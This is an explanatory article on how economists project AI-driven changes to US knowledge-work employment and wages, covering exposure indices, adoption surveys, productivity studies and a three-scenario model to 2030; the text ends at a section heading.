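# Projecting job losses and wages in knowledge work under rapid AI automation

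## What a projection of jobs and wages says

A labour-market projection estimates how many people will work in an occupation, and what they will earn, at some later date. Government statisticians have long made these projections from trends in population and industry. Since offices began using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, economists have also built projections that start from an assumption about AI. These projections estimate how the number of desk jobs, the pay for those jobs, and everyone else's pay would change if AI did much of the work that people now do at desks.

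Desk work here means the knowledge occupations, which several papers call cognitive occupations. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs. They employ about 62 percent of American workers, and current AI can directly affect their tasks. The other occupations, such as construction, repair, transport, food service and personal care, involve mostly physical or in-person work.

Published projections for 2030 differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, projects that US knowledge employment would fall by 0.5, 3.9 or 21.5 percent under three different sets of assumptions. The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) mostly expected the economy to stay close to its past trends, even though they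 expected AI to improve a great deal.

### Tasks inside an occupation

Nearly all of this work treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of a plumber, who diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains problems to customers as well as fixing pipes. AI can do or help with some tasks in a bundle but not others. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the working paper, uses the example of a nurse. AI might chart a patient's vital signs or order the ward's supplies on its own, which is *automation*, meaning the machine does the task in place of the worker. It might help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which is *augmentation*, meaning the worker still does the task, but faster or better. It cannot bathe a patient. It may also create *new tasks*, such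 as reviewing a care plan proposed by AI.

Korinek and colleagues distinguish automation from augmentation for each single performance of a task, which they call an instance, rather than for whole tasks or occupations. One law firm may hand a contract review entirely to AI, while a second has a lawyer do the review with AI's help and a third does not use AI. A projection therefore needs an estimate of the fraction of contract reviews handled in each way.

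*Displacement* is the loss of tasks or jobs that workers used to do, not counting any new work. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes an opposing reinstatement effect, in which new tasks create demand for labour. Its historical evidence suggests that this effect is substantial, since about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that, from 2011 to 2023, 18 percent of Americans held jobs introduced since 1970. Neither figure shows that new tasks arrive soon enough to replace the old ones or go to the people who lost them. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers.

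### Demand, supply and substitution

Demand for one kind of labour is the number of workers employers would hire at each wage. Supply is the number of people able and willing to do the work at each wage. Pay and jobs both fall when demand falls. If supply rises instead, because more people can now do the work, pay falls but jobs increase.

AI can change both employment and wages, but the direction of one does not reveal the direction of the other. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that computers changed over the past four decades. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult ones. Fewer people qualified for the remaining work, so wages rose by 39 percent while employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, tracking and pricing, to scanners and software. More people could do the rest, so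 wages fell by 13 percent while employment grew by 175 percent. The growth of online retail presumably accounts for part of that increase, since it also raised demand for warehouse labour.

Demand depends in turn on how customers respond when a service becomes cheaper. If AI halves the cost of preparing a tax return, most households will still file one return a year, so the country will need fewer preparers. But if AI halves the cost of translation, businesses may translate manuals, menus and websites that they would never have paid to translate before, and translators who work with AI may stay busy. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that whether exposure to AI helps or hurts an occupation depends on this customer response and on how many different tasks the job involves.

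Economists measure such responses with elasticities. The *elasticity of substitution* between two things is the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities people buy changes when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity of substitution, because many shoppers switch to margarine when the price of butter rises modestly. Kitchen cabinets and kitchen fitters have a low one, because extra cabinets can't replace a fitter. If cabinets become much cheaper, households order more kitchens, and fitters can charge more because every kitchen needs fitting. In the models, inputs like these are called *complements*, meaning that their elasticity of substitution is below one.

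When one task becomes cheaper relative to another, buyers shift spending towards it if the elasticity is above one and away from it if the elasticity is below one. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. At that value, if one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, its relative quantity rises by only about 5 percent, so buyers spend less on it in total and a larger share of their budget on the other task. Published estimates for kinds of work fall on both sides of one, so the elasticity is among the most consequential assumptions in any projection of pay.

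### The labour share and wage rigidity

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, software and data centres. Korinek and colleagues start from the conventional US figure of 60 percent. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The figures probably differ because statisticians compute the share in several ways.

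Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. An economy that produces $150,000 per worker and pays 60 percent of it to workers has an average wage of $90,000. If AI raises output to $165,000 per worker while the labour share falls to 56 percent, the average wage is $92,400. Output per worker rises by 10 percent, but average pay rises by less than 3 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation on its own always lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it, because income that used to go to wages goes to capital, and that new tasks for workers always raise it.

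When employers spend less in total on some kind of work, wages can fall or jobs can be lost. The split depends largely on *wage rigidity*, or how slowly pay falls when demand does. Employers typically reset base pay about once a year and seldom cut it in money terms. If a bank needs less analysis and cannot pay its analysts less, it employs fewer of them. Korinek and colleagues ran their most extreme case with both flexible and very rigid wages, keeping the technology the same. With wages that adjust at once, knowledge workers' pay ended 42 percent below the level it would have reached without AI, and their unemployment rate stayed under 3 percent. With very rigid wages, pay ended 3 percent above that level and 24 percent of knowledge workers were unemployed. A projection of wages that leaves out unemployment may therefore miss harm that takes the form of lost jobs.

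### Scenarios and forecasts

A *scenario* describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, with no probability attached. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and offer them as a way to compare the consequences of different beliefs about AI. British government departments similarly use *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of possible futures from the Government Office for Science, to stress-test policies.

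A *forecast* states what someone expects to happen. Karger and colleagues asked the same people for unconditional forecasts of the US economy, for forecasts conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each pace. With those probabilities, a reader can combine the conditional forecasts into a single forecast. Suppose a reader gives the three cases of Korinek and colleagues probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent (the weights are invented). The expected fall in knowledge employment is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.9 + 0.1 × 21.5, or about 3.6 percent, and well over half of it comes from the third case, which the reader thinks least likely. Lowering that case's probability from 10 to 5 percent would cut the expected fall by about a quarter, with no change to the model.

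Many public statements fit neither description. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. That statement includes neither a probability nor any assumptions that a reader could check.

### Reading "percent below the no-AI path"

Most projected changes in pay are differences from the *no-AI path*, the course wages would have taken without AI. Wages normally grow, so pay can end up well below that path without dropping below its current level.

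An insurance claims handler who earns $60,000 in 2026 would earn about $64,900 in 2030 without AI if pay grew by 2 percent a year after inflation. A projection that puts claims handlers "5 percent below the no-AI path" in 2030 means the handler would earn about $61,700 that year.

| Claims handler's pay, in 2026 dollars | 2026 | 2030 | Change since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI path | 60,000 | 64,900 | +8.2% |
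| 5 percent below the path | 60,000 | 61,700 | +2.8% |
| 10 percent below the path | 60,000 | 58,500 | −2.6% |

The handler in the middle row is better off than in 2026 but $3,200 a year worse off than without AI, so a news story could accurately report either a gain or a loss. The break-even gap in this example is 7.6 percent, and it widens over time because the no-AI wage path keeps rising. Inflation can hide even the loss in the bottom row. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, that handler's pay in current dollars still goes up every year.

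The same arithmetic applies to Korinek and colleagues' most extreme case, in which knowledge workers' pay ends 11.5 percent below its path. They describe wages in 2030 as "slightly lower" than in mid-2026. The fall over those three and a half years is about 5 percent with the rounded 2 percent wage growth in their text, or about 6 percent with the 1.67 percent in their model. This figure is also an average, because the model gives every knowledge worker, from filing clerk to surgeon, the same wage.

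The employment figures instead compare 2030 with mid-2026, and they count jobs as a share of a labour force that grows by a third of a percent a year. A 0.5 percent fall in knowledge employment on that measure could still mean slightly more people in knowledge jobs than today.

Nobody can observe the path that jobs and wages would have taken without AI, so modellers assume one, usually by extending past growth. Researchers who study what has already happened tend to estimate it from a comparison group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) estimates that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with employment of young workers in less-exposed occupations. This gap is not necessarily the share of jobs lost. If AI also pushes some young people into the less-exposed jobs, the comparison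 group grows faster than it otherwise would and the gap overstates the loss.

### Exposed tasks, lost jobs, unemployed workers and pay

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Readers often mistake it for a count of lost jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that AI could already take over tasks tied to 11.7 percent of the US labour market, under a headline about replacing nearly 12 percent of the workforce. The figure came from Project Iceberg, a labour market simulation by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The project's guide explains that a score of 12 percent refers to skills worth 12 percent of wages, "not 12% of jobs". It also says that the index leaves out employers' decisions and economic incentives, whereas Fortune had reported that the research concentrated on jobs where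 AI was competitive on cost.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. An invented example shows how much the figures can differ between stages. A country has 1,000 claims handlers, and AI could do or speed up half of their work. Insurers use it on half of that, or a quarter of all the work. In 15 of those 25 percentage points, AI handles the claims alone, which removes 150 jobs' worth of work. In the other 10, handlers work twice as fast, which saves another 50. Checking AI decisions and hearing appeals adds 40 jobs, and cheaper claims handling brings in enough new business for 60 more. That leaves 900 handlers. Insurers cut 70 of the 100 jobs by not replacing handlers who retire or quit, and the other 30 through layoffs. A few months later, 20 of the people laid off have found other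 work, 5 have stopped looking and 5 are unemployed.

In this case, exposure is 50 percent, job losses are 10 percent, and the unemployed make up half a percent of the original workforce. The 900 workers who remain might earn 5 percent less than they would have without AI. The young people who would have filled the 70 vacancies also lose out, but they appear in none of these figures.

Each quantity needs its own evidence. For exposure, researchers rate individual tasks or examine records of how people use AI. Anthropic notes in its labour market research that a teacher scores lower on exposure than someone whose whole job is remote computer work, because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. These ratings show where AI could matter, but not whether employers will act.

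Economists measure jobs with payroll records and employer surveys, which count filled positions by occupation but don't track people after they leave. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of employment in 337 American white-collar occupations, warns that its data miss workers who quit the labour force and people who never enter an occupation.

Unemployment figures come from household surveys, which classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is counted as unemployed but has no occupation. The figures also combine the effects of AI with those of other economic changes. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Viewed alone, the rise among the most exposed workers would have looked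 like an effect of AI.

Pay is the hardest of the four to interpret, because the average covers only people who still have jobs. Suppose an office has ten junior staff on $40,000 and ten senior staff on $80,000, so average pay is $60,000. If the office lets five juniors go, the average rises to nearly $67,000, though nobody has had a raise. Rising average pay in an exposed occupation is therefore weak evidence that AI has made its workers more valuable. To test that, economists have to follow the same people from one year to the next.

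## Measuring what AI can do, how widely it is used and how much time it saves

Korinek and colleagues project jobs and wages from beliefs about AI, using four main inputs: the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of the work on those tasks that people do with AI, the time saved, and the share of AI use that is automation. Other models need some or all of the same numbers. Researchers get them from task ratings, chat records, business surveys and experiments, all of which have known faults.

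### Rating tasks one by one

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Its current version has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model judge whether a large language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for each task, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do that alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software or the ability to read images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. Later researchers usually weight this average by the time each task takes.

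The table shows how this works for an invented legal assistant. The last column uses a second method, explained below, that counts only tasks people already use AI for.

| Task | Share of time | Could AI halve the time? | Rated score | Observed-use score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and filings | 30% | Yes, alone | 1 | 0.8 |
| Looking up rules and precedents | 20% | Yes, alone | 1 | 0.5 |
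| Searching the firm's own case files | 25% | Only with extra software | 0.5 | 0 |
| Meeting clients, going to court | 25% | No | 0 | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | 0.625 | 0.34 |

The rated score of 0.625 is a time-weighted count of tasks that AI could speed up greatly, with some tasks counted as half.

The half credit for tasks that need extra software or vision has a large effect on the results. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recomputed occupations' scores from the same 2023 ratings, using different amounts of credit for these tasks. The number of Americans in occupations that score above 0.5 is 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. No data can determine the right amount, because the question is how far to count a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet.

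The ratings also depend on who gives them and what they are told. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available AI models rate every task again, using a definition of AI updated to 2026 as a system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. The models received recent news and research on each task and facts about the workplace. They also had to break the task into steps and rate it by the step that takes the most time. They judged that AI alone could halve the time on at least as many tasks as GPT-4 had judged in 2023, but put far fewer tasks in the "only with extra software" class (12 to 24 percent, against 41 percent). With the added material, 39 million workers came out above 0.5, compared with 69 million when the same seven models rated the tasks without it.

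Human ratings are not a firm standard either. In *Execution and Evaluation*, four people scored 200 task descriptions on the simpler question of whether the work consists of producing something or judging it. They disagreed so much that the paper treats no single score as correct for a given task.

Another objection is that speed is the wrong test where mistakes can do serious damage. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, rated 2,087 work activities both for technical feasibility and for the damage a failure could do. Where an error could bring a serious lawsuit, they cap the activity's score at 0.3, and where it could injure or kill someone they set it to zero. They chose these limits themselves, but the limits account for risks that a time-saving test misses, such as when a hospital may not let AI write prescriptions even if it writes them quickly.

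### Recording what people use AI for

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, built a score from actual use by matching conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, to O*NET tasks. A task counts if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and if Eloundou and colleagues rated it 0.5 or higher. Its weight ranges from 0.5, if users always use Claude as an aid, to 1, if they always hand the task over completely.

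In the table above, the invented assistants hand over 60 percent of their drafting to Claude and get its help with the other 40 percent, so drafting scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. When looking up rules, they use Claude only as an aid, and they never use it on case files. The occupation's score falls from 0.625 to 0.34.

The gap is also wide in real data. In computer and mathematical occupations, the rated score is 94 percent, while observed use covers 33 percent. Part of the difference comes from the weighting and part from tasks that nobody brings to Claude. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no one using Claude for it. Pharmacies may face legal limits, or their software may not connect to an AI model.

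The observed score averages 0.22 in knowledge occupations, 0.01 in other occupations and 0.14 across the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues use 0.14 as the starting point for all their scenarios and call it conservative, because assistance gets only half weight and tasks for which AI is rarely used count as zero.

A bigger worry is that Claude's users do not represent the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use, but only 3.4 percent of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and produce 0.7 percent of conversations. Yin and Ogut rebuilt an exposure score from ten sets of usage records, keeping the rest of their analysis fixed. The estimated link between exposure and employment varied by a factor of 1.9, and it changed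 sign when they switched from Claude's consumer records to its business records. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme, 39 percent of the money would go to occupations that a ranking weighted to the workforce does not identify as exposed.

Massenkoff and McCrory use a minimum count rather than raw shares of conversations. This may reduce this problem but can't remove it, because tasks done by people who seldom use Claude are still more likely to miss the cut-off.

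The observed-use score also depends on the ratings, so it can't independently check them. About 44 percent of tasks score below 0.5 on Eloundou and colleagues' scale, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), and these get an observed score of zero however often people use Claude for them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a score combining use and ratings in this way can't serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

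A third way to measure exposure is to ask workers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were mostly above the observed score for their occupation and below the rated score. People with at least 15 years of experience gave a figure about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced workers may know more about what their job requires, or junior jobs may contain more of the work AI does well. The sample leans heavily towards programmers and managers who already use AI, so it probably overstates the share that the average office worker would report.

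### Which occupations score high and low

The indices agree most about physical work, which ranks at or near the bottom of all of them. The table also includes Schaal (2025). *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* scores tasks on features that should make them easy or hard to automate in the long run, such as how much digital training data exists, rather than rating current AI systems.

| Index | Basis | High scores | Low scores |
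|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ratings combined with Claude use to late 2025 | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | Cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers (all 0) |
| Mouchel and colleagues | Ratings by seven models, fitted to Claude use, November 2026 | Market research analysts (0.89), paralegals (0.86) | General paediatricians (0.05), court reporters (0.21) |
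| Gao and Huang | Feasibility, with limits for risky work, June 2026 | Data scientists (about 0.70) | Physical trades, high-stakes care |
| Schaal | Features of tasks, not current AI | Management, science and engineering | Maintenance, farming, construction |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, but the rankings are informative. Within knowledge work, an occupation's ranking can change a lot from one method to the next. GPT-4's 2023 ratings put court reporters at 0.96, paediatricians at 0.48, and market research analysts and paralegals at about 0.5. Paediatricians fit poorly into any model that divides the economy into two groups. In Korinek and colleagues' model, they face the same change in demand as programmers, although they score close to construction workers on the newest index.

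Exposure also rises with pay. In the calibrated version of Mouchel and colleagues' index, the best-paid fifth of workers average 0.42 and the worst-paid fifth 0.09. Older indices, built before chatbots, are a poor guide to exposure. Schaal finds that his scores correlate at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores but have no positive relationship with the older indices.

### How many firms use AI

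An exposure score describes which kinds of work AI can affect, but a projection also requires data on how often people use AI for that work. The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks.

In September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI "in producing goods or services," and by late 2025 about 10 percent did. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead about AI use in any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). A chart that joins the two series would show a surge that came mostly from the new question.

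The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, shows use rising on the same question from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey period that ended on October 4, 2026. For firms with at least 250 employees, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives an average of 40.7 percent over the latest six surveys. Because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" since October 19, 2026, with a note that this is the new name for AI, and the change may cause another break in the data.

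Other surveys give very different numbers because they ask different people different things:

- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.
- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.
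- According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The series appears to come from Ramp, a company-card provider, whose customers may not resemble American businesses in general.

All the firm figures are hard to use in a projection because they count firms, not the work done with AI. If 40 marketing staff at an insurer with 1,000 employees use a chatbot, the insurer counts as an adopter, and all 1,000 employees count toward the employment-weighted figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Even within those functions, staff may use it for one report and not for the next.

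Firm surveys can also miss some AI use, because the person who fills in the form may not know that colleagues paste emails into a chatbot. Korinek and colleagues note that workers used generative AI in their own tasks at 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function.

Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for 10 percent of the work on affected tasks. They based this judgement on the surveys, since nobody has measured the share directly. Combined with the exposure figure of 0.14, the 10 percent figure implies that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work in the economy. Current surveys cannot rule out a share of 20 percent, which would double that estimate.

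### How much time AI saves

Economists usually state time saved as a gain in natural logarithms. A gain of 0.30 means a worker produces about 1.35 times as much in the same time, or needs 26 percent less time for the same work. A gain of 0.45 means 1.57 times as much, or 36 percent less time. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios between these two values, citing field trials and studies of leading firms. They contrast this range with an estimate of 1.6 from conversations with Claude, which would mean people work about five times as fast.

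*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study, covers 5,172 customer-support agents at one company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. It did so in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less experienced agents and close to zero for the best agents. In logs, the average gain is 0.14, half the lowest starting value in the scenarios.

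In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools of late 2026 are much better, so the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to programming today. The programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about surveys, such as Anthropic's, in which 86 percent of Claude users report working faster.

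Average effects in trials also hide differences between people. Schaal describes an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from GPT-4 over WhatsApp. The stronger entrepreneurs did better and the weaker ones did worse, the reverse of the pattern among the support agents.

Evidence from inside AI companies points to larger gains. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Anthropic sells these tools and hires people who are good at using them, so its results may show what is possible rather than what is typical. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

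The figure of 1.6 comes from Tamkin and McCrory's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read conversations and estimate how long a professional would have needed for the task with and without AI. This method is likely to give a higher figure than a trial for several reasons. People bring a chatbot the tasks they expect it to help with, while a trial such as the one with support agents measures everything the workers do in an hour. The conversations also leave out the time users then spend checking, correcting and using Claude's answer. And the time the task would have taken without AI is only Claude's estimate.

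Checking AI output can take up much of the time that AI saves. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half of their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. People who skip some of the checking save more time but accept more mistakes, which measures of speed don't capture.

The trial figures are closer to what an employer gains today across a whole job, while the chat figure is closer to what AI can do for a well-chosen task. The chat figure may also suggest where the average could go as firms reorganise work around AI. In their most extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume the gain will reach half of the chat figure by 2030.

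### Telling automation from augmentation

Researchers also use the usage records to estimate how often AI replaces the worker. An AI model sorts each conversation by how the user and Claude share the work. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, as in "translate this document", or only sends the result back for changes, such as asking for a more casual email. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, works on a text together with Claude or asks for feedback.

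In September 2025, Anthropic classed about 50 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, as automation. The figure was 77 percent for business use through the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that augmentation had grown to just over half of chat use, while automation still dominated API use.

Much of the difference comes from how the two products work. When an insurer's software sends thousands of claim forms to Claude for summarising, nobody is there to type a reply, so almost every request looks like delegation. In a chat window, a person reads each answer and can respond. Businesses also tend to connect their software to Claude for tasks they can specify in advance, which are the easiest to delegate.

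People delegate more to AI in some products than in others, even for the same task. Anthropic's June 2026 report compared the company's chat products with Claude Code, its tool that lets an AI agent work on a computer. The typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one took a single human instruction. Claude Code users gave the AI more freedom on average, even when both groups used the same model. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of this difference to people delegating the same tasks more fully. The automation share could therefore rise as workers move from chat to agents, even if the models stopped improving.

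These labels describe conversations, but a projection depends on what happens to jobs. The labels can overstate or understate how much human work AI replaces. A translator who asks Claude for a first draft and then spends two hours revising it is counted as automation, though the translator is still doing much of the work. A shop owner who goes back and forth with Claude over a lease is counted as augmentation, though a lawyer may have lost a client. The second case is not rare, since 27 percent of users in Anthropic's survey said that AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Nobody has yet measured how far the two errors cancel out.

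### Old readings and open signs

Most of these inputs are out of date by the time a projection uses them. The usage data behind the 0.14 figure are from late 2025, about a year before the newest models. Yin and Ogut note that Anthropic's usage releases from December 2024 to February 2026 spanned five versions of Claude, so data that are a year old can be three or four model versions behind. The feasibility ratings still in wide use describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and the customer-support study used an even older model.

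The way people work with AI has also changed. Anthropic revised its methods in 2026 because chat transcripts no longer captured the long tasks that agents carry out on their own. By August 2026, agents at the company were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. Few employers are near that ratio, and the Census figures suggest that adoption in the wider economy grew by about two-fifths in eleven months. The starting values in current projections are therefore probably too low, though nobody can say with confidence by how much.

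Even an up-to-date exposure score would not show whether an occupation will gain or lose jobs, or whether its pay will rise. That depends partly on what workers do once AI produces the first version. *Execution and Evaluation* compares two occupations in which AI reduces the human work of producing things by 10 percent. The labour needed for the same output falls by 7.5 percent where producing makes up 60 percent of the tasks and checking the rest. It falls by 5.7 percent where producing makes up 40 percent, though both occupations could have the same exposure score.

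The effect on employment also depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper. Output would have to grow by about 8 percent in the first occupation and about 6 percent in the second to keep employment steady. A projection has to base its figure for that growth on an assumption about demand.

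## A scenario model of the US economy to 2030

Korinek and colleagues assume that extra sales absorb about half of the labour that AI saves. Suppose AI lets lawyers review contracts 57 percent faster, and the price falls to match. Clients then buy about 25 percent more reviews, and law firms need about 20 percent fewer hours of lawyers' time. If AI reviews the contracts without lawyers, the firms need none of those hours. Korinek and colleagues then project the effects on US output, pay and jobs up to the start of 2030.

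Anthropic, which published the model in September 2026, sells the technology whose effects the model describes. The work comes from the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic (2026) set up to study the effects of AI using information available inside the company. It is hard to say which way Anthropic's commercial interest would bias the results, since the company may gain if readers think AI is powerful but may lose if they fear for their jobs. Readers can check the equations and inputs in the paper and try their own numbers in an online tool. Anthropic also names 18 outside economists who commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and says it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several of them pointed out that pay in the occupations AI affects most might diverge from pay elsewhere, and Anthropic then added this to the model.

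### Two groups of workers

The US government sorts occupations into 22 broad categories. Korinek and colleagues put twelve of them, with 62.4 percent of workers, in the knowledge group. Some of the twelve are desk work, such as law, finance, computing and office administration, but the group also includes teachers, nurses, doctors, social workers and shop cashiers. The other ten categories cover the trades, transport, food service, factory work, farming, cleaning, policing and health aides.

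Anthropic's companion page says that coders and call-centre agents might have to become electricians or nurses, because AI affects those jobs less. In the model, however, a coder who becomes an electrician leaves the knowledge group, but one who becomes a nurse stays in it and faces the same fall in demand as before.

AI changes tasks only in the knowledge group. Before AI arrives, all workers earn the same wage. Once AI starts to displace knowledge workers, each group has its own wage, which all its workers earn.

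### The five inputs

A scenario consists mainly of five numbers about AI. Four are the main inputs already described: *tasks affected*, weighted by pay; *diffusion*, the share of the work on those tasks that people do with AI; the *gain per task*, in logs; and the *automation share*. The fifth, *new tasks per automated task*, is the amount of new knowledge work that appears for each unit of work AI takes over.

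All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates of tasks affected and diffusion. The table shows each scenario's values at the start of 2030. The last two rows are calculated from the inputs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
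| The same gain as output per hour | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.23 times |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Human work lost to automation, after new tasks | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |

AI use is 7.5 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the loss of human work is 27 times as high. This is because a larger share of the AI use in the extreme scenario is automation, and no new tasks make up for the lost work.

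The 2030 values are assumptions, though Korinek and colleagues give reasons for them. The figures for tasks affected range from the low end to near the high end of what raters judged feasible for language models in 2023. The figures for new tasks are based on historical rates. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks appeared about as fast as automation removed old ones between 1947 and 1987, and about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario assumes that the later pattern continues, and the other two are less favourable to workers.

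Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require both AI systems that improve themselves and rapid adoption, so it is not simply a faster version of today's trends.

### From cheaper tasks to more output

The inputs first determine how much more the economy can produce with the same workers and equipment, which economists call total factor productivity. For the substantial scenario, the approximate calculation is:

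0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

Multiplying 0.30 by 0.40 gives the 12 percent of human work that people do with AI. The 0.45 is the saving on each piece of that work. The 0.6 is human work's share of the cost of everything the economy produces, and capital accounts for the rest. Simple multiplication slightly overstates large changes, so the exact solution is lower, at 2.9 percent. The same calculation gives 0.7 percent for the modest scenario and about 14 percent for the extreme one.

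The automation share does not appear in this sum. If AI cuts the cost of a contract review by a third, productivity rises by the same amount whether the lawyer keeps the work or loses it. But automation moves the lawyer's pay for that review to the owners of the software and computers, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper.

In the substantial scenario, a 3 percent gain in productivity raises GDP by 8.3 percent, mainly because businesses invest more. The stock of buildings, equipment, software and data centres ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns a little over 40 percent of income by then, so the extra investment adds between 5 and 6 percent to output. Higher unemployment reduces output by about half a percent. The GDP projections therefore depend heavily on how quickly the economy can build and pay for new capital.

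Owners of capital also get much of the benefit. Higher demand for capital raises its rent by 4.6 percent, which accounts for 1.8 percentage points of the 2.9 percent productivity gain. The remaining 1.1 points go to workers, who start with 60 percent of income, so average pay rises by about 1.9 percent.

### From more output to fewer knowledge jobs

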